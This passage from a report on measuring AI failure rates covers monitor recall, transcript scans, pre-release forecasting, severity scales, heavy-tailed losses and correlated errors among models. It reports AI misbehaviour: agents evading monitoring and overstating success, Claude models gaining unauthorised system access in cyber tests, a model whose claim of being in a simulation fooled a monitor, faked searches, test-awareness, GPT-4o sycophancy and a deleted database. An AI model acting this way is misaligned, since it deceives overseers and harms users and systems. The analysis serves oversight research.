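"Below 0.01%" is therefore a limit on the rate of failures the monitors found. To put a limit on the model's actual failure rate, we also need to know the monitors' recall, which is the share of failures they catch.

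Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives some evidence about the recall of two monitors. One reads only the model's outputs, including its written reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts. They cover most internal users, with sampling for some kinds of traffic. In tests, the outputs-only monitor flagged 96% of one set of conversations in which the model misbehaved stealthily, but 72% of a set of artificial examples. It also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand.

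There is much less evidence on the second stage. Anthropic's researchers added five known bad transcripts to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four, which is consistent with any recall between 28% and 99%. The researchers did not run a similar test for flags from the outputs-only monitor, and they regularly changed the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall. Twice, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because its filters concentrated on other risks.

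Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing enough for others to list these gaps. The published rates are probably not wrong by a factor of 100 for blatant behaviour, but the evidence does not rule out a large error for subtle behaviour. A stronger statement would give the number of confirmed cases, the number of completions monitored, the share of planted cases that the whole pipeline surfaced, and the upper bound on the failure rate calculated from those three figures.

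Measuring failures per completion also makes the rates look small, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If each task had 200 completions and each bad completion fell in a different task, a rate of 0.01% would affect 2% of tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each occurred in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The two sources cover different agents and define misbehaviour differently, so the similar percentages don't prove anything about either.

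### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic published a much larger search in September 2026, as part of its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for other incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. These came from its red team (staff who probe models for dangerous abilities), evaluations, training environments, logs of subagents and other sources, so they were not a sample of customers' conversations.

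The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of those it searched. Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

A random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had only about a 1.5% chance of including any of the seven runs that made up the four incidents. An exhaustive search was better suited to finding them, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for Claude in ordinary use, because dividing seven by 481 million would mix cybersecurity tests with training runs in which the model had no chance to attack anything.

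The conclusion that there were no further incidents also depends on the scan's recall. The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but that result would be consistent with a recall as low as 47% even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan.

An earlier, smaller search had already missed an incident. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, it identified a fourth in transcripts where Claude also had internet access. The July search had left those transcripts out, so a better detector would not have helped. The benefits agency could make the same mistake if it sampled from its web log and forgot the separate log for its telephone line.

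Anthropic also tested whether its offline monitor would have caught three of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Recall measured on one model may therefore be far off for the next model, and it can be lowest in the cases that matter most.

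### Forecasting live rates before release

OpenAI has tried to predict a model's live failure rates before release and then check the predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. An AI grader counted the failures. After release, they ran the same grader on live conversations and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

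For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts across the releases usually fell within a factor of two to five of the live rate. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change much better than OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation.

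The simulation's forecasts were compared with a simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours and less accurate for nine, and it was no better on the main overall score. Its advantage was in predicting substantial changes in failure rates, which developers most need to know about before release. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours with such changes.

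Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and change things as they go. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, among other aids, an AI judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

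A forecast can match the measured live failure rate even when both are wrong. If the grader misses half the failures in each, both rates can be half the true figure. OpenAI's method checks only the forecast, so people still have to check the grader.

### Why test rates and live rates differ

Live traffic can differ from the traffic in a test. OpenAI's figures leave out business customers, users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. If people upload their most complicated problems as files, the true rate across ChatGPT could be higher than measured. People also change what they ask once they have a better model.

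Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, the copies labelled 99% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it behaves differently in one. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend), GPT-5.2's own reasoning also included mentions of being evaluated in 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of live conversations.

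If a model suspects it is being tested, the measured failure rate could be too low or too high. It will be too low if the suspicion makes the model behave well. But in Anthropic's simulated versions of its cybersecurity incidents, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake, so those rates may be too high. An operator can't correct this error with a standard adjustment and needs to compare test rates with live ones.

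Some failures leave no trace in the records that an operator searches. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges on those platforms. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off the recording of flagged traffic, so finding dangerous exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. A dashboard that counted flags would have shown none from this source, just as it would if nobody had made a dangerous request. Operators should therefore publish the share of traffic their detectors covered and count missing data as unknown.

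Other failures don't show up in the log. When the benefits assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she can't get housing support, she may thank it and close the page. If the answer is wrong because of a detail she didn't type, such as a disability, a caseworker who reads the transcript will see nothing wrong. The agency could find some of these cases by contacting a random sample of claimants a month later and working out from their full circumstances what the assistant should have told them.

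## Reporting how severe the worst failures are

A prevalence estimate gives every failure equal weight, whether a claimant loses a bus fare or her home. Operators can account for severity by multiplying the number of failures by their average severity, but the result can hide the failures that do most of the harm.

### Why an average misleads

Imagine two versions of the benefits assistant. One makes 10,000 errors a day that cost £10 each. The other makes one error every ten days that costs £1 million. In both versions, errors cost an average of £100,000 a day, or 1p per request.

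They call for different safeguards. The agency could deal with the £10 errors by staffing a corrections desk and fixing the answers that go wrong most often. With more than 400 errors an hour, it would soon see whether a fix had worked. It would have to prevent the £1 million errors, perhaps by requiring a person to approve any action that could cost that much. It would also take longer to see whether this safeguard had worked, because if these errors occur at random, about half of all weeks will pass without one.

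Pan and colleagues give a simple formula for risk:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity of the violations that occur. For the two versions of the assistant, the formula gives 0.001 × £10 and 0.00000001 × £1,000,000, which are both 1p. That average is enough to set a compensation budget over many years, but it can't help the agency choose safeguards.

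Rabanser and colleagues use the same formula for their safety score, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for violations of low, medium and high severity. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, so an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. If the first makes trivial slips and the second exposes customers' data, few people would call them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues also report violations separately by severity level, which is more informative than the safety score, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

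### Heavy tails and short records

Pan and colleagues warn that the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a failure costs at least *x* is

(x₀ / x)^α

Here x₀ is the smallest possible cost, and the exponent α controls how quickly large losses become rare. The average cost is αx₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1. With a minimum cost of £10, the model gives:

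| Exponent α | Average cost of a failure | Share of the total cost from the costliest 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £15 | 5% |
| 2 | £20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | £30 | 22% |
| 1.1 | £110 | 66% |
| 1 or less | No finite average | Not defined |

Real losses have a ceiling, so their average is finite, but that average may depend heavily on the ceiling. With α at 0.5, raising the ceiling from £1 million to £1 billion multiplies the average by about 32.

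A short record can badly understate losses like these. Suppose people bring legal claims against the agency over the assistant's mistakes, and claims ten times as large are a tenth as common (an exponent of 1).

| Size of claim | Claims a year | Average cost a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1,000 | £1 million | Almost 100% |
| £10,000 | 100 | £1 million | Almost 100% |
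| £100,000 | 10 | £1 million | 99.995% |
| £1 million | 1 | £1 million | 63% |
| £10 million | 0.1 | £1 million | 9.5% |
| £100 million | 0.01 | £1 million | 1% |

The long-run cost is £6 million a year, but nine years out of ten have no claim of £10 million or more, and those years cost an average of £4 million. An auditor who looked at only one of those years would underestimate the long-run cost by a third. When a £100 million claim arrived, the assistant would look far worse, although it hadn't changed. Even a ten-year record would have about a 90% chance of containing no £100 million claim. If still larger claims were possible, each further row would add another £1 million a year, which is why the average has no limit when α is 1.

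An operator with heavy-tailed losses should therefore publish the largest loss so far and the length of the record alongside any average.

### Building a severity scale

The benefits agency can build a severity scale in four steps, before anyone grades a reply.

1. Describe each level by what happens to the claimant. "Goes without rent money for a month" is easier to grade consistently than "high impact".
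2. Raise a failure by one level if nobody can undo the harm. The agency can make up a late payment in full, but a claimant who has missed a legal deadline may lose the same sum for good.
3. Record the number of people affected separately. An eviction harms everyone in the household, so ten grave errors might affect 25 people. If the number of people changed the level, a thousand lost bus fares could rank with one lost home.
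4. Record how long each failure took to detect. A wrong deadline that a caseworker spots the next day costs a telephone call, but the same error may cost months of benefit if nobody notices until the deadline has passed.

Graders should base the severity level on the harm that would plausibly follow if nobody caught the error. Otherwise, a dangerous reply would count as slight whenever the claimant checked it with someone else. The agency can report the actual harm in a separate column.

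With invented detection times, the assistant's 10,000 daily errors might look like this:

| Level | Harm to the claimant | Can the agency undo it? | Errors per million requests | Errors a day | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Loses time or less than £100 | Yes | 900 | 9,000 | 2 days |
| Moderate | Gets £100 to £1,000 late | Yes, with back payments | 90 | 900 | 2 weeks |
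| Serious | Loses £1,000 to £10,000, or goes weeks without money for food or rent | Partly | 9 | 90 | 6 weeks |
| Grave | Loses her home, or suffers a comparable loss | Rarely | 1 | 10 | 4 months |

Each rate needs its own confidence interval. Relative to the rate, the interval will usually be widest for grave errors. The last column may be the most useful to the agency's managers, because in this example the worst errors also take the longest to find.

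### Aviation's severity classes

Aviation regulators allow a failure to be more likely if it would do less harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of airliners, sets out these classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
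| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. Failures with no effect on safety have their own class, which has no probability limit. The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines and warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely, because such calculations are uncertain.

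It therefore requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, regardless of its calculated probability. Manufacturers must also eliminate significant hidden failures, such as a broken backup, as far as practical.

The agency could set limits with the same spacing, allowing moderate errors on one request in 1,000, serious errors on one in 100,000 and grave errors on one in 10 million. The assistant would meet the first two limits but make grave errors at ten times the rate the third allows. These limits would cover errors from all causes combined, whereas the FAA's apply to each failure condition separately. The agency could also copy the single-failure rule by ensuring that no wrong reply can make someone lose her home unless a second safeguard also fails.

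### Nuclear power's two limits

Nuclear regulators often set separate limits for two stages of an accident. In core damage, the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail, but the containment building may still hold the radioactive material. In a large early release, much of that material escapes before the authorities can protect people nearby. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses guidelines of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release per 100,000. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the NRC's guidance on proposed changes to existing plants, advises operators to use both guidelines. It calls the figures indicative and doesn't require operators to calculate a plant's total risk if a change would add very little risk.

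A plant can meet one guideline and miss the other. Suppose a reactor would suffer core damage once in 20,000 years, and its containment would fail early in half of those accidents. It comfortably meets the first guideline, but it would have a large early release once in 40,000 years, which is two and a half times as often as the second guideline allows.

The agency could likewise publish two figures for a grave error, one counted before an automatic check and one after. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies a day that would wrongly lead a claimant to lose her home, and the check blocks 90 of them. The ten that get through show the harm to claimants, and the 100 drafts show how much the agency depends on the check. If an update raised the number of such drafts to 200 while a better check blocked 190, ten a day would still reach claimants, but a failure of the check would do twice as much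 damage.

Countries don't agree on where to put these limits or what they cover. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) found that national criteria for core damage range from one in 10,000 to one in a million per reactor-year. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Some countries define a large release by the quantity of radioactive caesium, and others by consequences such as long-term relocation. If an AI company published a count of "major incidents" without defining the term, readers similarly wouldn't know what the count covered.

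Limits tied to a particular technology can also go out of date. Core damage, for example, means little for a molten-salt reactor, whose fuel is already liquid. In March 2026, the NRC issued a licensing rule that can apply to any type of reactor (NEI Magazine, 2026). According to Gordon and colleagues, the new approach measures consequences for the public and the environment. Similarly, if the agency bases its severity scale on what happens to claimants, it can keep the scale when it replaces the model.

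### Exceedance curves

A severity scale sorts failures into a few levels. An exceedance curve gives more detail by plotting how often harm of at least a given size occurs. Safety engineers call it an F–N curve when it plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses one point on such a curve as a limit. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. Limits on the risk to each individual don't cover such accidents, since a chemical plant can pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be capable of killing hundreds at once.

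The figure came from a political judgement about a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Investigators had estimated the risks from the installations, and Parliament discussed their reports. After improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide to judging safety at major chemical sites, covered other numbers of deaths by assuming that the point lay on a line with a slope of −1. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear regulator uses a slope of −2, so its limit falls a hundredfold for the same increase in deaths.

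| Deaths in one accident | British limit for industrial sites, extended | Dutch limit for nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 250 million a year |

The Dutch limit leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the comparison is rough. Much of the difference reflects what each regulator is willing to tolerate, which no formula can determine.

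The slope is disputed. Ten accidents that each kill ten people cause as many deaths as one that kills 100, so it isn't obvious that the single accident deserves a stricter limit. The withdrawn guidance reported that research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and it preferred the expected number of deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* requires judgements about safety measures to take into account the possibility of many people being killed "in one go". An operator can publish the whole curve without resolving this, because readers can then apply whichever weighting they think is right.

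For the benefits assistant, the curve could measure the claimant's loss in pounds. This table compares the current version with an invented replacement:

| Loss of at least | Current version, failures a day | Replacement, failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| £100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| £1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| £10,000 | 10 | 30 |
| £100,000 | 0.01 (one every 100 days) | 0.1 (one every ten days) |

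On logarithmic axes, the current version's curve is a straight line with a slope of −1 up to £10,000. It then drops steeply, because few claimants have £100,000 to lose. The replacement halves the error rate, but the curves cross at £1,000, and above that the replacement is worse, with three times as many losses of at least £10,000. An agency that looked only at the error rate would probably adopt it.

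The agency could add a limit by publicly choosing one point and drawing a line through it. If it tolerated one loss a day of £10,000 or more, a line with a slope of −1 would allow one loss of £100,000 or more every ten days. The current version exceeds the first limit tenfold but easily meets the second.

### When no grave failure has occurred

A new service may have no grave failures on record. Its operator can still publish four kinds of evidence about them.

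If a sample contains no grave errors, the agency should publish an upper bound next to the zero. By the rule of three, even 3 million randomly sampled replies with no grave error would be consistent with up to 10 grave errors a day.

Near misses are failures that something stopped before they did harm. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring the share of unsafe actions that an operator's controls intercept before they have any outside effect. If a check blocked *B* unsafe replies and catches a share *c* of them, the expected number that got through is

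B × (1 − c) / c

Suppose that last month the agency's check blocked 990 replies that could have led someone to lose her home, and that it caught 99% of planted errors in tests. About 10 more such replies probably got through. If the agency knows of no grave failures from that month, it probably hasn't found them yet.

A change in the number of near misses is hard to interpret without the catch rate, because the number can rise when the assistant gets worse or when the check gets better. Managers who treat every near miss as a sign of poor performance give staff a reason to stop reporting them.

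Precursor events are faults that could lead to a grave failure if something else also went wrong. Suppose the benefit rules are out of date 12 times a year, the automatic check is offline 1% of the time, and half of the affected claimants act on a wrong answer without asking anyone else. If only one claimant is at risk each time, multiplying these figures gives 0.06 grave failures a year, or about one every 17 years. The agency can measure each figure long before a grave failure occurs. But the multiplication assumes that the rules and the check fail independently, and one faulty update could easily cause both failures.

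Limits on what the system may do can cap the harm even if nobody knows how often it will fail. If the assistant can make emergency payments of up to £500, and the payment system accepts no more than 100 a day, wrong payments can't cost more than £50,000 a day. Pan and colleagues advise defining an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. They say a separate control that the agent can't override must enforce the restrictions. An instruction in the prompt is a much weaker safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the coding platform Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

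An outsider can check a payment limit by inspecting the payment system and trying to exceed the limit in a test, which takes far less work than verifying a failure rate of one in a billion. But even a limit of zero doesn't stop an assistant from giving bad advice, such as wrongly convincing a tenant that she has no right to housing support.

### Objections to publishing severity

Some operators may object that severity scores are subjective. People can reasonably disagree about whether a month without rent money is worse than a leaked medical record, and HSE accepts that there are no agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person. The choice of weights can also change the result. Of the two agents that tie at 0.99 under Rabanser and colleagues' weights, the one with high-severity violations would be 25 times worse if a high-severity violation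 counted 100 times as much as a low-severity one.

But an error rate that ignores severity also uses weights, since it counts every failure equally. The agency can reduce the subjectivity by having two caseworkers grade each serious case independently and publishing how often they agree. It should also publish the number of failures at each severity level, so that readers who disagree with its weights can apply their own.

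A second complaint is that worst cases are speculative. HSE records the argument that decisions based on worst cases may bear little resemblance to reality and systematically overestimate risks. NRC's *NUREG-1150*, a study of severe accident risks at five US nuclear plants, advised caution about estimated core damage frequencies below one in 100,000 a year because of remaining uncertainties. Such uncertainty is a good reason to distrust an AI company's claim that its catastrophe rate is one in a billion.

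Uncertainty can also hide risks. The same study reported that years of operation and analysis had revealed types of failure that engineers had previously not recognised well, including failures of the seals on coolant pumps. The NRC says that the risk from anything left out of an analysis is difficult, if not impossible, to measure. An operator can therefore separate failures that have happened from those it has estimated and those it can only describe. For failures it can only describe, the operator should explain how they could happen and what would stop them, without inventing a probability.

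Publishing figures on the worst failures could frighten people away from a useful service. HSE mentions "undue alarm and despondency" as a possible result of planning around worst cases. "The assistant makes 3,650 grave errors a year" is alarming, but the agency can put it in context by adding that a claimant who asks 20 questions has about a one in 50,000 chance of a grave error, and by giving the number of grave errors caseworkers would have made on the same requests. If that number were 10,000 a year, claimants who went back to the telephone out of fear would be taking a larger risk.

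People will care about rare disasters whether or not the benefits agency publishes its figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, a public consultation supported licensing for adventure activities, even though the historic risk of death was low. If the agency has already published its estimate of grave errors and its plan for dealing with them, people will have more reason to trust its explanation when one makes the news. It can still withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the exact wording that gets past a check, and show them only to its regulator.

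## Reporting failures that happen together

A severity scale shows how badly a failure can hurt a claimant, but not how many claimants one fault can hurt on the same day. Suppose two versions of the benefits assistant each answer 10 million requests a day. The steady version gives about 10,000 wrong answers every day. The clustered version gives none for 99 days, then a million on the hundredth, when a fault makes one answer in ten wrong.

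| | Steady version | Clustered version |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong answers in 100 days | 1 million | 1 million |
| Wrong answers on the worst day | About 10,000 | 1 million |
| Shifts needed to correct the worst day's errors | 417 | About 41,700 |
| Chance that a claimant who asks 20 questions in a day gets a wrong answer | 2% | 88% on the bad day, 0.9% on average |

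Both versions have the same error rate and long-run error count, but they burden the corrections desk differently. With 417 shifts a day, the desk can keep up with the steady version, but it would need 100 days to work through a million errors that arrived at once. Claimants would wait 50 days on average for a correction, and some would miss filing deadlines.

The clustered version misleads fewer claimants, because each one affected gets more than two wrong answers on average. Its errors also have a single cause, so one repair stops them all, and software might find the affected replies and send corrections in bulk. An agency with good tools for this might even prefer the clustered version.

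Clustering also weakens the evidence from testing. If caseworkers grade replies from one randomly chosen week, they have a 93% chance of missing the bad day. If they miss it, they will find no errors, however many replies they grade. The agency needs to grade many replies drawn from many different days.

### Where shared failures come from

The most obvious source of failures that happen together is a shared model or update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over a Thursday and Friday, and by Sunday staff could see something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took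 about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's user base as 500 million people a week. That figure is only an upper limit on how many people the update reached, since OpenAI gave no count of sycophantic replies.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A gradual release protects users only if someone measures the failure the update causes. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so testing them separately would not have been enough.

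Organisations can also fail together because they use the same supplier. On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers new detection settings that crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in its checking program let the faulty file through. The company released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind, but it had no staged release for this kind of settings update. It promised one afterwards. Staff had believed the update was safe partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked.

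The 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how badly a percentage can describe a failure that hits many machines at once, although it wasn't an AI failure. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It attributes the broad economic and social effects to the fact that many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. A failure rate per machine gives a hospital's admissions computer the same weight as a rarely used laptop.

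An event that affects many inputs at once can cause failures together, even when nobody has changed the system. On the morning after a budget, hundreds of thousands of people might ask the benefits assistant about a payment that isn't yet in its rules database. Similarly, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at the same time during a power cut in San Francisco. Tests on last month's questions or on ordinary streets would not reveal these failures.

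Finally, models from different companies can learn the same mistakes. These may never cause an outage, but when an operator uses one model to check another, or a claimant asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

| Source | What can limit the damage | What would add little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model or update | A gradual release that tests for the relevant failure, and a quick way back to the old version | More servers running the same version |
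| Shared supplier | Staged updates, or a second supplier | Backup machines with the same software |
| Shared input condition | Pre-approved text and extra caseworkers for new topics | A second model with the same out-of-date rules |
| Mistakes that several models have learned | An official calculator or a caseworker | A majority vote among similar models |

### What a backup is worth

Nuclear engineers have published guidance on common causes since the 1970s, as Rausand and Lundteigen recount in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, because one shared cause can defeat the purpose of having a backup. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which splits the failures of each unit into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes each unit independently. If one unit fails with probability *q*, the chance that two both fail is

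[(1 − β)q]² + βq

For three units, the first term is cubed and the second stays the same. Suppose the agency installs identical copies of an automatic check, and each copy fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two copies both fail | Three copies all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
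| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), adding a third copy reduces the risk of total failure by less than 1%. If the copies failed independently, it would make total failure a thousand times rarer. The agency would reduce the risk far more by halving β, perhaps by giving the second copy its own database and updating it a day after the first copy's.

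The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, notes that it assumes every unit in the group fails when the common cause occurs. In practice, a bad update might disable three copies out of ten. Analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which allow for only some of the units failing together. They also have to decide which units belong in a group, usually by looking for a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC warns that uncertainty about grouping can lead analysts to overestimate the risk of shared failure, as an operator would by treating every AI model in the world as one group.

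To estimate β for a second AI model that checks the assistant's answers, the agency could have that model answer a random sample of 200 questions that the assistant got wrong. If the second model gets 60 of them wrong, β is about 30%, give or take six percentage points. Both models would then be wrong on about 3,000 requests a day, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

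Engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. The researchers ran every program on the same million test cases.

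Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never met made related errors in handling the harder ones.

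The developers of language models have more in common than those students did, because they train their models on much of the same text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses how shared data can cause joint failure, in which every model is wrong about the same case. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and the developers share a random sample of *n* records, the chance that the sample includes nobody from the group is (1 − p)^n. For a group of one person in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000 records, that chance is 37%. If the sample misses the group, every model trained on it could fail the same people while remaining accurate for nearly everyone else. A claimant in an unusual situation might get the same wrong answer from the assistant, its automatic check and any other chatbot she consults.

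Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of results on multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For the 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

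Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Faults in the answer key may explain part of this overlap. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, the study counts them as sharing an error. Models, like people, also pick the same wrong options when those options are tempting. Neither explanation would easily account for the shared errors in a further test, in which 20 models scored job applicants, although that test relied on subjective human ratings.

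Shared mistakes also affect automated checking. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading less accurate models overrated them, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The benefits agency should therefore expect its AI detector to miss more errors if the detector uses the same model as the assistant.

### Counting independent judges

A panel of ten AI judges sounds ten times as informative as one. If their errors are correlated, however, it contains less information. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong together. Averaging *n* independent judgements divides the variance of the error by *n*. When the judgements are correlated, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as that. The panel is therefore as good as this number of independent judges:

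n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten judges and ρ at 0.4, the effective number is 10 ÷ 4.6, or about 2.2. Adding judges cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. For two units that rarely fail, ρ nearly equals β, since the chance that both fail is q² + ρq(1 − q).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language questions. Most questions asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

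Some of those questions were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with the majority of people wasn't always mistaken. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

Three other studies used the same formula or can be converted to it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to 50 questions at a time. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters,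 and using 40 copies made almost no difference.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

| Study | Panel | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
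| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Ten judges | 3.5 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of one small model | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten forecasters from different model families (calculated) | 2.2 |
| Spiro | Three models from different companies (calculated) | 1.2 |

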